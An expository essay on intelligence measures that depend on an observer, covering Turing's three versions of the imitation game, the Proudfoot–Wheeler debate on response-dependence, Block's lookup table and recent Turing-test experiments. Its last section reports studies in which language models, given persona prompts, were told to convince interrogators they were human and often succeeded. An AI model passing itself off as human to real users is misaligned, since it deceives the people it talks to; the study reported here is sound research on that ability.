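# Measures of intelligence that depend on an observer, compared with the Turing test and universal intelligence

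## What it means for a measure of intelligence to depend on an observer

A measure of machine intelligence turns a record of what a system does into a score, which can be a number, a rank, or a pass or fail. The best known is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Different judges may reach different verdicts on the same machine. Legg and Hutter count this against the test in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), their survey of such proposals. One property they look for in a test is that it be "objective", meaning that it does not appeal to the opinions of human judges.

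A measure without a judge can still depend on an observer. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence uses the lengths of computer programs, which depend on the machine someone chose to run them on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, scores a process by how improbable its result looked beforehand, which requires somebody's probabilities. In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski (2023) asks when one reasoner would adopt another's judgement as its own. Orseau, McGill and Legg ask whether a goal or a plain mechanism better explains a system's behaviour, and the answer depends partly on how likely each explanation seemed at the start.

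In each of these measures, the observer is whatever supplies the judgement, set of probabilities or reference language on which the score is based. It may be a person, a model or a purely formal choice. A measure is observer-relative if its score for the same agent can change when only the observer changes.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how a program held typed conversations roughly in the manner of a psychotherapist. ELIZA scanned a sentence for keywords, cut the sentence up with a template and put the pieces into a stock reply, so that "I am" followed by any words could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. When a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a purpose, not that he is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum argued that users made the same generous assumption about ELIZA, and that they themselves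 supplied the knowledge and insight they found in it. He hoped that his explanation would undo this effect. A reader who understands the procedures thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity instead of as intelligent, although its code has not changed.

### Agents, policies and environments

To say exactly what stays the same, we need a description of the agent that leaves out the observer. Legg and Hutter take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ (a number, zero or more), the agent responds with an action $a$, and repeating this exchange produces a history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$ The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible next action given the history so far. The environment, $\mu$, likewise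 gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. For a chess program, the observation is the board position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The opponent is part of the environment.

One score follows at once, the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i} r_i \,\Big|\, \mu, \pi\Big]$$

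With the chess rewards above, this is the chance of winning the game. Legg and Hutter identify the agent with its policy and place no restrictions on its inner workings. Two programs that choose the same moves with the same probabilities therefore count as the same agent, even if one calculates its moves and the other looks them up in a table.

An observer's model is a separate set of probabilities, covering what the observer expects the agent to do and what the observer expects to result. The observer can be confident about the result without being able to predict the actions. Demski discusses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend is driving to the airport. The observer has no idea which way the friend will turn at the next junction, but is confident that the car will arrive in good time.

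Several measures convert such probabilities into bits. An event with probability $p$ has an improbability of $-\log_2 p$ bits. Heads on a fair coin has 1 bit, one particular outcome among 32 equally likely ones has 5 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. The logarithm is convenient because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits add.

### Instrument, parameter, or part of the concept

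An observer can enter a measure in three quite different ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A room has a temperature whether or not anyone reads the thermometer, and misreading 21 degrees as 27 doesn't change it. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) want agency to be the same kind of fact. They distinguish the capacity to act from the behaviour that displays it. The best poker player at the table can lose on bad cards, so an observer who judges only by results will sometimes miss the capacity. They propose looking inside the system to check whether the way it transforms inputs changes with its own past activity, which they regard as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

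Velocity works differently. A passenger asleep on a train moves at 0 km/h relative to the seat and at 120 km/h relative to the track. Nobody has misread anything; the question "how fast?" has no answer until someone states the frame of reference, and the observer's contribution is to state it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency is like this. On their account a frame consists of four commitments:

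- where the boundary runs between the system and its surroundings;
- which variables belong in the causal picture, since this decides whether the system counts as the source of its own actions;
- what makes a goal a meaningful one;
- which changes of behaviour count as adaptation.

Much of the argument depends on the commitment about goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees", and a rock on a slope fits "has the goal of rolling downhill". Abel and colleagues also cite research on inferring goals from behaviour, which shows that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system might do. So behaviour alone can't determine which goals are real, and some further principle is needed. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as Abel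 and colleagues also claim. They themselves suggest that one might prefer whichever frame predicts or explains best. They present the case as purely philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame, and leave open both how to choose one and how agency relates to intelligence.

Kagan and colleagues object that the view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. As it stands, the objection would also apply to a train's velocity, which is a fact about the train even though it is relative to a frame of reference.

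A concept is response-dependent if it applies to things partly because of how suitable observers, suitably placed, respond to them. On one long-standing view, colour is such a concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out the philosopher Crispin Wright's version of this view. Suppose that a thing is red if and only if people judge it red under certain conditions, and that the same holds for a surface being square. Neither statement settles which side explains the other, a matter Wright calls the order of determination. For shape, the natural answer is that people judge the surface square because it is square. On this view of colour, a thing is red because suitable observers, suitably placed, judge it red. Whether intelligence is response-dependent is disputed, and some remarks that Turing made in 1948 can be read as suggesting that it is.

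An observer can be wrong about a response-dependent property. For colour, Wright requires the surface to be in full view, fairly still, not too far off and in good light (outdoors, out of the shade, at noon on a cloudy summer's day). He also requires an attentive observer with normal eyesight who has the concept in question. A colour-blind observer can therefore get the colour wrong, and so can anyone in a dim room. But setting up these conditions can change the colour being judged. Suppose a chameleon on a green carpet is red in the dark, but turns green when someone switches on the light to judge it. Everyone would call it green under good conditions, although it was red before the light came on. Judging a machine under special conditions may raise the same difficulty, if arranging them alters what the machine does.

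One person can fill several of these roles at once. For example, someone who reports a temperature in Fahrenheit and misreads the thermometer has chosen a parameter, the unit, and has also acted as a faulty instrument.

### When the observer is wrong

Observer error bias is a systematic shift of a score, up or down, that comes from a mistake or a limit in the observer's model and not from the agent. If $s(\pi, o)$ is the score that observer $o$ gives to policy $\pi$, then

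$$s(\pi, o) = t(\pi) + b(\pi, o) + \varepsilon$$

where $t$ is the correct score, $b$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages out to zero over many trials. What "correct" means depends on the observer's role. For an instrument, $t$ is the fact that the instrument is there to detect. Where the observer supplies a parameter, there is no $t$ until someone has fixed the parameter, and the error lies in misapplying it, as when a driver clocks a train against a car that he wrongly takes to be parked. For a response-dependent concept, $t$ is the verdict of suitable observers under suitable conditions, and $b$ is an individual's distance from that verdict.

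Legg and Hutter mention a human contestant who failed a Turing test. A judge took the contestant for a machine because, the judge said, nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. The judge had too narrow an idea of what people know and would presumably fail any Shakespeare scholar. Running the test again with the same judge would not help, because repetition reduces random error but not bias. Repetition would help with the unlucky poker player, because the cards even out over enough hands.

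Two observers can also disagree without either making a mistake. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes researchers who draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Realists hold that intelligence is a single capacity on which all systems can be compared, while pluralists hold that there are many such capacities, each tied to a setting. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would work badly in a forest. A pluralist sees no sense in asking whether the ant is more or less intelligent than an animal that steers by landmarks. When larger language models do better on test after test, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, and a pluralist sees systems optimized for tests that people happened to choose. Oldenburg and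 colleagues argue that more data will not settle the disagreement, because the two sides disagree about what the data are evidence of.

Not every dispute about intelligence comes from a difference between observers. For example, some researchers think that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, while others attribute the jump to pass-or-fail marking. Researchers can at least check that explanation by marking the same answers on a graded scale.

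A biased score may still be useful. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer and by how much, and it can be wrong only about whether a room is above or below a fixed temperature. Similarly, if $b$ is the same for all agents, the ranking is still correct and only judgments against a pass mark are unreliable. If $b$ varies between agents, the ranking may be wrong too. A measure is legitimate, in the sense used here, if its score supports the comparisons people use it for. (Demski uses "legitimacy" for a different concept.) It is therefore worth asking, for every observer-relative measure, which way a faulty observer pushes the score and which comparisons the score still supports.

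### A chess program and two observers

Suppose a program finds the only winning move in a chess position with 32 legal moves, and its score is the observer's surprise at that move, in bits. A novice who knows little beyond the rules considers all 32 moves equally likely, so the program scores 5 bits with him. The programmer ran the same code on the same position that morning, so she gave the move probability 1, and the program scores 0 bits with her. After eight such positions, the program's total is 40 bits with the novice and 0 with the programmer.

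The programmer scores the program 0 because she has the better model of it, not because she made a mistake. Under this rule, a better model can lower the score to 0, much as Weizenbaum described people moving a program to the shelf of curios once they understand it. The novice's score is higher because he can foresee less of what the program will do. Their scores of 40 and 0 don't support any conclusion about the program, since the difference comes entirely from what the two people knew.

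One repair is to ask what would happen if the moves were chosen at random, instead of what the observer expects of this program. The programmer then also gets 1/32 and 5 bits. Demski points out that such a baseline is not what the observer believes. In the airport case, the observer believes that the friend will arrive whichever turns he takes, so to get the baseline the observer has to remove the friend's competence from the model and leave everything else in place. This is easy in chess, because the rules specify the alternatives. Demski doubts that there is a clear way to do it in general, and suspects that any method would already need a way to detect agents.

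Even with a baseline, an observer can judge programs badly. Suppose the score is now how improbable it is that a randomly chosen move would be at least as good as the one the program played. In an easy position, program A plays one of the 8 moves out of 32 that win equally well. In a hard position, program B plays the only winning move, a queen sacrifice. A novice sees that A's move wins but overlooks the other seven, and he thinks B's sacrifice is the worst move on the board, so he gives A the higher score.

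| | Moves at least as good, in fact | Correct score | Moves at least as good, by the novice's count | Novice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 8 of 32 | 2 bits | 1 of 32 | 5 bits |
| Program B | 1 of 32 | 5 bits | 32 of 32 | 0 bits |

The novice's bias is +3 bits for program A and −5 bits for program B, and he ranks them in the wrong order. Scoring a thousand more positions of the same two sorts would only make him more confident in that ranking. His scores still support comparisons between moves he can judge for himself, such as an immediate checkmate and losing a queen for nothing. He would do better to score whole games, since a novice can recognise checkmate as well as a grandmaster can. If the two programs faced the same opponents, most of the remaining error would then be luck, which more games would reduce.

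## The imitation game and what a judge's verdict measures

Turing described the imitation game three times, and each time he specified what sort of person should judge it. Discussions of the game almost always cite the version in his 1950 paper.

### Chess, conversation and a radio jury

The earliest version of the imitation game is in "Intelligent Machinery", a report that Turing wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It involves three men, A, B and C, of whom A and C are rather poor chess players. B works a "paper machine", following written rules with pencil and paper to do by hand what a programmed computer would do. C plays against either A or the paper machine, sending his moves to another room, and may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. Turing had done a less tidy experiment of this kind himself. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020) points out in *Rethinking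 Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that a person with a rulebook was the only programmable computer easily available at the time.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced chess with conversation on almost any subject. The game starts without a machine. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead her and the woman tries to help her. Then a computer takes the man's part, a human being takes the woman's, and the interrogator has to find the human. Turing asked whether she would go wrong as often with the computer as she did with the man. If $e$ is the share of games in which she makes the wrong identification, the computer does well when

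$$e_{\text{computer}} \ge e_{\text{man}}$$

So if the man fools her in 30 games out of 100, the computer has to fool her in at least 30.

This comparison gives some protection against a gullible interrogator, who will make more mistakes in both games. But an interrogator who guesses at random is wrong half the time whoever is playing, so every machine does well with her. The comparison also helps little if she judges one contrast well and the other poorly. Someone who is good at telling men from women but has never thought about computers might be wrong in 10 games out of 100 with the man and 40 with the computer. An engineer who misses nuances in conversation might get the opposite result with the same program.

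The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. A jury replaces the single interrogator, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jurors, who should not be experts about machines. Proudfoot adds in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that the jury may ask anything and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

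Turing therefore limited what the judge knows in both 1948 and 1952: C plays chess badly, and the jury contains no experts on machines.

### The man who has found out the rules

Turing gives his reason in the last section of the 1948 report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan behind it, we feel little temptation to "imagine intelligence". One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

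Weizenbaum made the same observation about ELIZA eighteen years later. But Turing also mentions behaviour that seems to have no plan. A machine that picks its chess moves at random is hard to predict, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Observers seem to get the impression of intelligence only when they can see that the behaviour has a plan but can't see how the plan works. In a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing said that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than as thinking. He said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand.

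All this concerns what people regard as intelligent. Turing does not say whether the man who has found out the rules is wrong about the object now, was wrong before, or has no fact to be wrong about. Most of the disagreement about what the game measures comes from different answers to this question.

### Behaviour, or evidence of something behind it

Turing is usually read as a behaviourist, someone who thinks that having a mind consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known formulation in 1981. Under what he called the Turing test conception, intelligence is a disposition to respond sensibly in words to any sequence of words, so a machine with that disposition is intelligent regardless of how it works inside.

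Proudfoot raises three objections to this reading of Turing. First, the game measures the interrogator's response, and a machine can succeed because she is gullible or its programmer is lucky, so the game would be a very roundabout test of behaviour. Second, a behaviourist could set the machine some cognitive tasks, with no deception and no human rival. Third, Turing's 1948 remark implies that the properties of the object, including its behaviour, don't by themselves determine whether it is intelligent.

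The objections to the game's design seem weaker than the one about Turing's words. Nobody can write down in advance every sensible reply to every possible question, so a behaviourist needs a person to recognise sensible replies when they come. The human contestant serves as a control, showing how an ordinary person's replies fare with the same interrogator. On this view, the interrogator is a measuring instrument, and the game's odd design helps compensate for its unreliability. But this doesn't explain why Turing gave the judge's state of mind as much weight as the object being judged.

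In papers from 1976 onwards, James Moor treats passing the test as evidence of thinking. He argues that we explain what other people do by supposing that they process information in certain ways, and that if a machine passed a rigorous test, we would have good inductive grounds for supposing that it thinks too. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion. In an earlier essay, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Proudfoot grants that this is an advantage, since a poor performance in later games can then count against an impressive one. But she objects that we would learn nothing from the test about intelligence itself except that success indicates it, whereas Turing was interested in what intelligence is.

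Proudfoot also relies on an exchange in the radio discussion. Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. Proudfoot says that Turing agreed; Wheeler, another philosopher, says only that Turing didn't object. Either way, the exchange supports her view less than she wants. A ban on looking inside the machine is a rule for running the game, and Moor can accept it. An examiner who marks anonymous scripts never meets the candidates but still treats the marks as evidence of what they know. The remark about donkey-work is harder for Moor to accommodate, because it suggests that finding the inner process would make us less inclined to speak of thinking.

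### Proudfoot's criterion

Proudfoot proposes that "emotional concept" was Turing's term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. She takes the "if and only if" formula for red, replaces "red" with "intelligent", and then makes three changes.

- She drops "only if". Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and fail the game for that reason, as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Success is therefore sufficient for thinking but not necessary.
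- She fills in the conditions and the observer. The conditions are an unrestricted game, in which the interrogator can raise almost any topic. The observer is an "average interrogator", which means someone who is not an expert about machines.
- She confines the criterion to the actual world, to deal with machines that could exist only in imagination.

The result is that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game played in the actual world. Proudfoot adds in a footnote to an earlier paper that the computer must fool the interrogator at least as often as the man does, and Wheeler argues that this is what "appearing intelligent" means in the game.

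If he is right, the interrogator doesn't have to think that the machine is intelligent, only that it is the human being. A machine that pauses before a sum and gets it slightly wrong looks more human but not more intelligent. Proudfoot accepts that the machine must disguise its speed and accuracy at arithmetic, and mentions that critics call this the problem of artificial stupidity. A colour theorist doesn't face this mismatch between response and property, because the response that matters for red is that the thing looks red.

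Her reading has the advantage of explaining a step that others find puzzling. Turing began with "Can machines think?", replaced it with a question about whether a computer could do well in the game, and called the new question a variant of the old one. The substitution makes sense if anything taken for a thinker under the right conditions is a thinker.

She finds the same pattern in what Turing wrote about free will. Ada Lovelace had said that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and Turing took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, but admitted that this was sometimes because he had calculated in a hurry. He took surprise more seriously when a learning machine, like a pupil, did something interesting that its teacher had not anticipated. He was then inclined to say that the machine had originated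 something. The teacher was to be a competent schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings. So Turing distinguished surprise caused by an observer's carelessness from surprise that is evidence of originality, but he let even the second kind depend on what the observer doesn't know.

### The lookup table

Block objects to the behaviourist conception with an imaginary machine that does well in the game by looking up its replies. Suppose programmers list every conversation an interrogator could have in an hour and write a sensible reply for each point in each conversation. When a message arrives, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the reply stored next to it. This machine has the disposition in Block's formulation, but few people would say that it thinks.

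The table would be absurdly large. If the interrogator had only 10,000 messages to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go in

$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80}$$

different ways, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block himself concedes that the machine is possible in logic and not in physics. Proudfoot's "actual world" clause uses this concession. Her criterion covers only machines that could really sit down to a game, so a machine that could never exist is no counterexample to it.

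She thinks Turing had seen the problem. In the radio discussion, Newman said that the Manchester computer could find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation, if one didn't mind waiting "thousands of millions of years", and Turing replied that time was the real technical difficulty. Newman was talking about a search, while Block's machine uses a stored table, so this is indirect evidence of what Turing would have said to Block, though the practical objection is much the same.

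Whether the clause answers the objection depends on what the criterion is for. The clause works if we want a rule for deciding about machines that someone might put in front of a judge, because nobody will ever produce the full table. Smaller tables do exist, in chatbots that print canned remarks, and researchers can test whether those fool anybody. But Block's example also raises the question of why the table would not be thinking, and the clause excludes the table without giving a reason. The obvious answer is that the table works in the wrong way inside. Proudfoot can't give that answer, because on her reading success in the game is enough to make a thing intelligent and no inner process is.

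Proudfoot considers in a footnote what would follow if someone could build the table. She cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argues that such a table could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program. In that case, she says, its success would not be a false positive on either the behaviourist or the inner-process reading. It would presumably not be one on her own reading either, since the interrogator would be just as convinced. The table is less of a problem for Moor, because discovering it would give us new evidence and we would change our minds.

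### Wheeler's objection

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but thinks Proudfoot attributed the wrong version of the idea to him.

In what Wheeler calls the transparency model, having a property is just producing the right response. A thing is red if it gives normally sighted people red sensations in normal light. In the reference-fixing model, our responses only pick out what we are talking about. People first identified water by its look, feel and taste, and the word came to refer to whatever caused those responses. That turned out to be H₂O, so a sample that didn't look or feel like water would still be water if it had the right chemistry. Likewise, fool's gold isn't gold, even though it produces the right responses.

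Proudfoot declined to choose between versions, arguing that the question is anachronistic and that Turing's remarks suggest both. Wheeler replies that Proudfoot has chosen without admitting it, because her claim that a machine's inner computation is not evidence of intelligence makes sense only on the transparency model. In the reference-fixing model, the interrogator provisionally counts the machine as intelligent, on the presumption that it has whatever underlies intelligence. Wheeler takes this to be a computational profile, a way of processing information that brains and electronic circuits could share.

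He gives several reasons for thinking that this is the better model, both for Turing and in itself.

In his 1948 sentence, Turing gives the properties of the object as much weight as the judge's state of mind, but the transparency model seems to give those properties little role. Proudfoot can answer that they help to cause the response. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014), she goes further and says that the object's own qualities are part of what makes it intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier essay, where she says that if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is intelligent.

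An AI researcher might refuse to call a program intelligent because she understands it. Wheeler is sure that Turing would have thought her mistaken. On the transparency model, her only possible mistake is that she is not an average interrogator, so the expert is wrong because she disagrees with the novice. On the reference-fixing model, she is wrong about the fact of whether the program has the right profile.

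Wheeler also suspects that the transparency model is circular, because it explains intelligence through an interrogator's judgement, which itself requires intelligence. Red sensations can explain what it is to be red without this problem, since an observer doesn't have to be red to have one. He presents the circularity as a threat rather than a refutation, and it is less of a threat to a criterion that states only a sufficient condition.

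A reference-fixing verdict can be withdrawn. If the machine passes and we later find a lookup table inside, we can say that it only seemed intelligent, as fool's gold only seems to be gold. This answers Block's objection without Proudfoot's clause about the actual world, and it gives the reason that the clause leaves out.

This is attractive as advice on how to treat a verdict, because it lets us correct one. It is less convincing as an account of Turing. He never says that the man who has found out the rules is mistaken, and the argument about the expert depends on Turing thinking so. Wheeler's model also requires a set of standard examples, like rivers and lakes for water, and for intelligence these would presumably be human beings. They might turn out to share a specifically human way of processing information. A machine that passed by some other method would then only seem intelligent,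 as fool's gold only seems to be gold, although Turing wanted to leave room for machines that think quite differently from people. Wheeler doesn't say which profile is the right one, so it is hard to know how serious this problem is.

### Emotion as prejudice

Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves think Turing was warning us about how we judge intelligence. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, quotes Millican as saying that these judgements depend on our own assumptions and can even be emotional, and that we should "guard against this". According to Proudfoot, Gonçalves (2020), who studies Turing's ideas in their historical and social setting, similarly thinks Turing had in mind the hostile reactions of people who were sure that machines could never think.

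Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word "emotional" in three ways. He called some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional", meaning that argument could not affect them. He described communicating with a learning machine "unemotionally" when its teacher used signals other than reward and punishment. And he called the concept of intelligence emotional, in a passage that does not mention bias. She thinks Gonçalves conflates "emotional" with "purely emotional". She adds that a warning against imagining intelligence would be hard to reconcile with a game in which the machine succeeds when the interrogator does imagine it.

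The senses are not as separate as she suggests. Wheeler points to an earlier page of the 1948 report, where Turing discusses objections that come from human pride and religious feeling. Turing says these objections need no refutation but can't be wholly ignored, because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical". That reasoning gives Millican and Gonçalves some support. The design of the game gives them a little more, since hiding the machine is what one would do to stop a judge from marking it down for looking like a machine.

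Millican also thinks that Turing may have been careless, and cites the remark by Turing's friend Robin Gandy that the 1950 paper was meant more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. Proudfoot makes the good point in reply that the statement about emotional concepts comes from the 1948 report, which Turing wrote for the laboratory's executive committee and which nobody suggests he wrote as propaganda.

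### Can a verdict of this kind be objective?

Gonçalves raises another objection that applies even if Proudfoot is right about what Turing meant. He calls a decision objective only if it depends solely on the object's properties, as measured by a scientific instrument. Legg and Hutter similarly complain that the test relies on human opinion. By his standard, Gonçalves says, a response-dependent notion of intelligence is "mathematically empty" and would not help anyone build an intelligent machine. He adds that engineers would do better to build something that merely deceives, and that "mechanical parrots" could pass the test.

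Proudfoot concedes that the criterion is subjective if "objective" means independent of minds. She proposes instead that a judgement is objective if it is free from personal biases and idiosyncrasies, and argues that the game can meet this standard. Typed messages hide irrelevant features such as the machine's appearance. Interrogators are cautious because they don't want the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person. And if they tend to see human qualities everywhere, over enough trials this should affect the machine and the human contestant equally. This last point depends on having two contestants at once. Wheeler mentions that when judges meet one candidate at a time, they regularly take humans for machines, presumably because they are trying too hard not to be fooled.

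She answers the charge of emptiness by arguing that anyone trying to build a human-level machine has to know when they have succeeded. She adds that a series of games can measure progress, with a child as the human contestant at first and an adult later. She sees no reason to expect that a machine built only to deceive would do best. She answers the objection about parrots by saying that the full lookup table would be too slow.

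These replies deal well with biases that differ from one judge to the next, but less well with a bias that nearly everyone shares. Suppose that most people take polite hesitation as a sign of a human being, and that a machine hesitates more politely than people do. More interrogators won't remove the effect, and the human contestant makes it worse. For Moor this would be observer error bias, since the interrogators would overrate what is going on inside the machine. Proudfoot can call it an error only if she can show that something was wrong with the interrogators or with the game. If the interrogators were average and the game was fair, then in her view their shared response is what makes the machine intelligent.

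On Shlomo Danziger's reading, by contrast, a machine is intelligent if society perceives it as a potentially intelligent entity, and the game matters because success in it would eventually cause people to see machines that way. Proudfoot points out that Turing called it absurd to settle whether machines can think by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". Turing did predict that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, which gives Danziger some support. But Turing also noticed that people who learn how a machine does something tend to say that they wouldn't call it thinking. Proudfoot gives a later example from February 1996, after the chess computer Deep Blue had won a game against Garry Kasparov. The New York Times quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as saying that he used to think chess required thought and now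 realised that it didn't. If success often has that effect, it is an unreliable way to get society to see machines as intelligent.

### One machine, two panels

Suppose a machine does well with a panel of average interrogators in 1952. Seventy years later, the same program, unchanged, does badly with a panel that is just as average for its time but whose members have used chatbots since childhood.

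A behaviourist of the kind Block described would say that both panels were trying to detect the same disposition in the machine and that at least one of them was wrong. Moor would treat the two results as conflicting evidence about the machine's inner processes. Wheeler would let an inspection of those processes overrule either panel. Millican's view is similar, since he would reserve the word "intelligence" for sophisticated information processing for some purpose, and he wants us to discount differences between the panels' assumptions. On all four views, a panel's verdict is a claim about the machine that can be false.

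In Danziger's account, whether a machine is intelligent depends on how a society regards it. If people in 1952 saw the machine as potentially intelligent and people now do not, it has stopped being intelligent, even though only the people have changed.

For Proudfoot, the verdict describes a relation between the machine and average interrogators, but she doesn't specify what period the interrogators come from. Her criterion is only a sufficient condition for thinking, so the machine's success in 1952 shows that it was thinking then, but its later failure doesn't show whether it still thinks. To settle that, she would have to decide whose responses count. She could fix on the interrogators of one period, much as she already fixes on one world, and the machine would then remain intelligent however much later judges learned. Or she could let the average interrogator change over time, in which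 case a machine might need a better program every few years to keep meeting the same criterion.

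## Turing tests with real judges

Most researchers who run the imitation game recruit interrogators from among students or through websites that pay people to take part in studies. The result is the percentage of games in which those particular interrogators mistook the machine for the human.

### Two strangers on a split screen

In the best-known recent experiment, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose first results circulated in 2025, each interrogator exchanged text messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and an AI system. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. The experiment was run first with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. After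 exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested three large language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B). They also tested Weizenbaum's ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch an obvious machine. A short prompt told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. A longer "persona" prompt also gave it a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

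| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human. With the short prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are not as good at working out how to do so. Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine the result, because every program follows instructions that somebody wrote. That seems right, provided the result is credited to GPT-4.5 with the persona. If an agent is its policy, GPT-4.5 with a persona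 and without one are different agents, and only the first did well.

LLaMa with the persona also fared differently with the two groups of interrogators, winning 65% of its games on Prolific and 45% among the undergraduates. The undergraduates may have had an advantage because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they were more accurate than the Prolific interrogators with nearly every kind of question. The human witnesses also differed, since they came from the same group as the interrogators, and the machine differed slightly because Jones and Bergen adapted the background information in its prompt to each group.

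### What 50% means, and what 73% means

Every game ends with a choice between one person and one machine, so

$$\text{machine's win rate} = 1 - \text{interrogators' accuracy}$$

An interrogator who can't tell the machine from the human will pick the machine as the human half the time, whatever she bases her choice on. Jones and Bergen therefore say that a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

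Bored interrogators who guess will also produce a win rate of 50%, but ELIZA's result helps estimate how many guessed. If no attentive interrogator would ever pick ELIZA as the human, its 23% came entirely from guesses. Half of guesses go to the machine, so about 46% of the verdicts would be guesses. If GPT-4.5 with the persona faced the same share of guessers, it must have won about 93% of its other games. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50% and can push one past it only by luck. The true share of guesses was probably lower than 46%, because many people who picked ELIZA gave a reason, such as "I don't think AI would be so rude".

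A result "not significantly below 50%" is also easy to get in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 32 of its 76 games on Prolific, or 42%, which was not significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen don't claim that it passed, since it clearly failed with the undergraduates. GPT-4.5 with the persona is a much stronger case because it won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups.

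A rate above 50% is an odd sort of success, though, because anyone who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 with the persona would have been right in 73% of its games. The interrogators were therefore responding to some real difference between the machine and the people, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen admit that in one sense the model failed to be indistinguishable from people. They answer that people differ in this way too, since if two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly seem more human. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

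On their account, the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's "internal model" of a human being, or how badly it fits her model of an AI. It doesn't directly measure how humanlike the witness is, so a machine can beat real people by being closer to what the interrogator expects of people.

### Turing's own benchmark, and longer games

Turing's benchmark was the rate at which a man could pass for a woman with the same sort of interrogator, not 50%. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) measured both the man's rate and a computer's at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games of each kind, in person and with no time limit. They kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the games with a computer because Turing had wanted interrogators who were not experts. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of the man-woman games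 (57%) but in only one of the games with GPT-4-Turbo (3%), so the model failed by a wide margin on either benchmark. The man's rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but Temtsin and colleagues still recommend running the man-woman game because it is the comparison Turing asked for.

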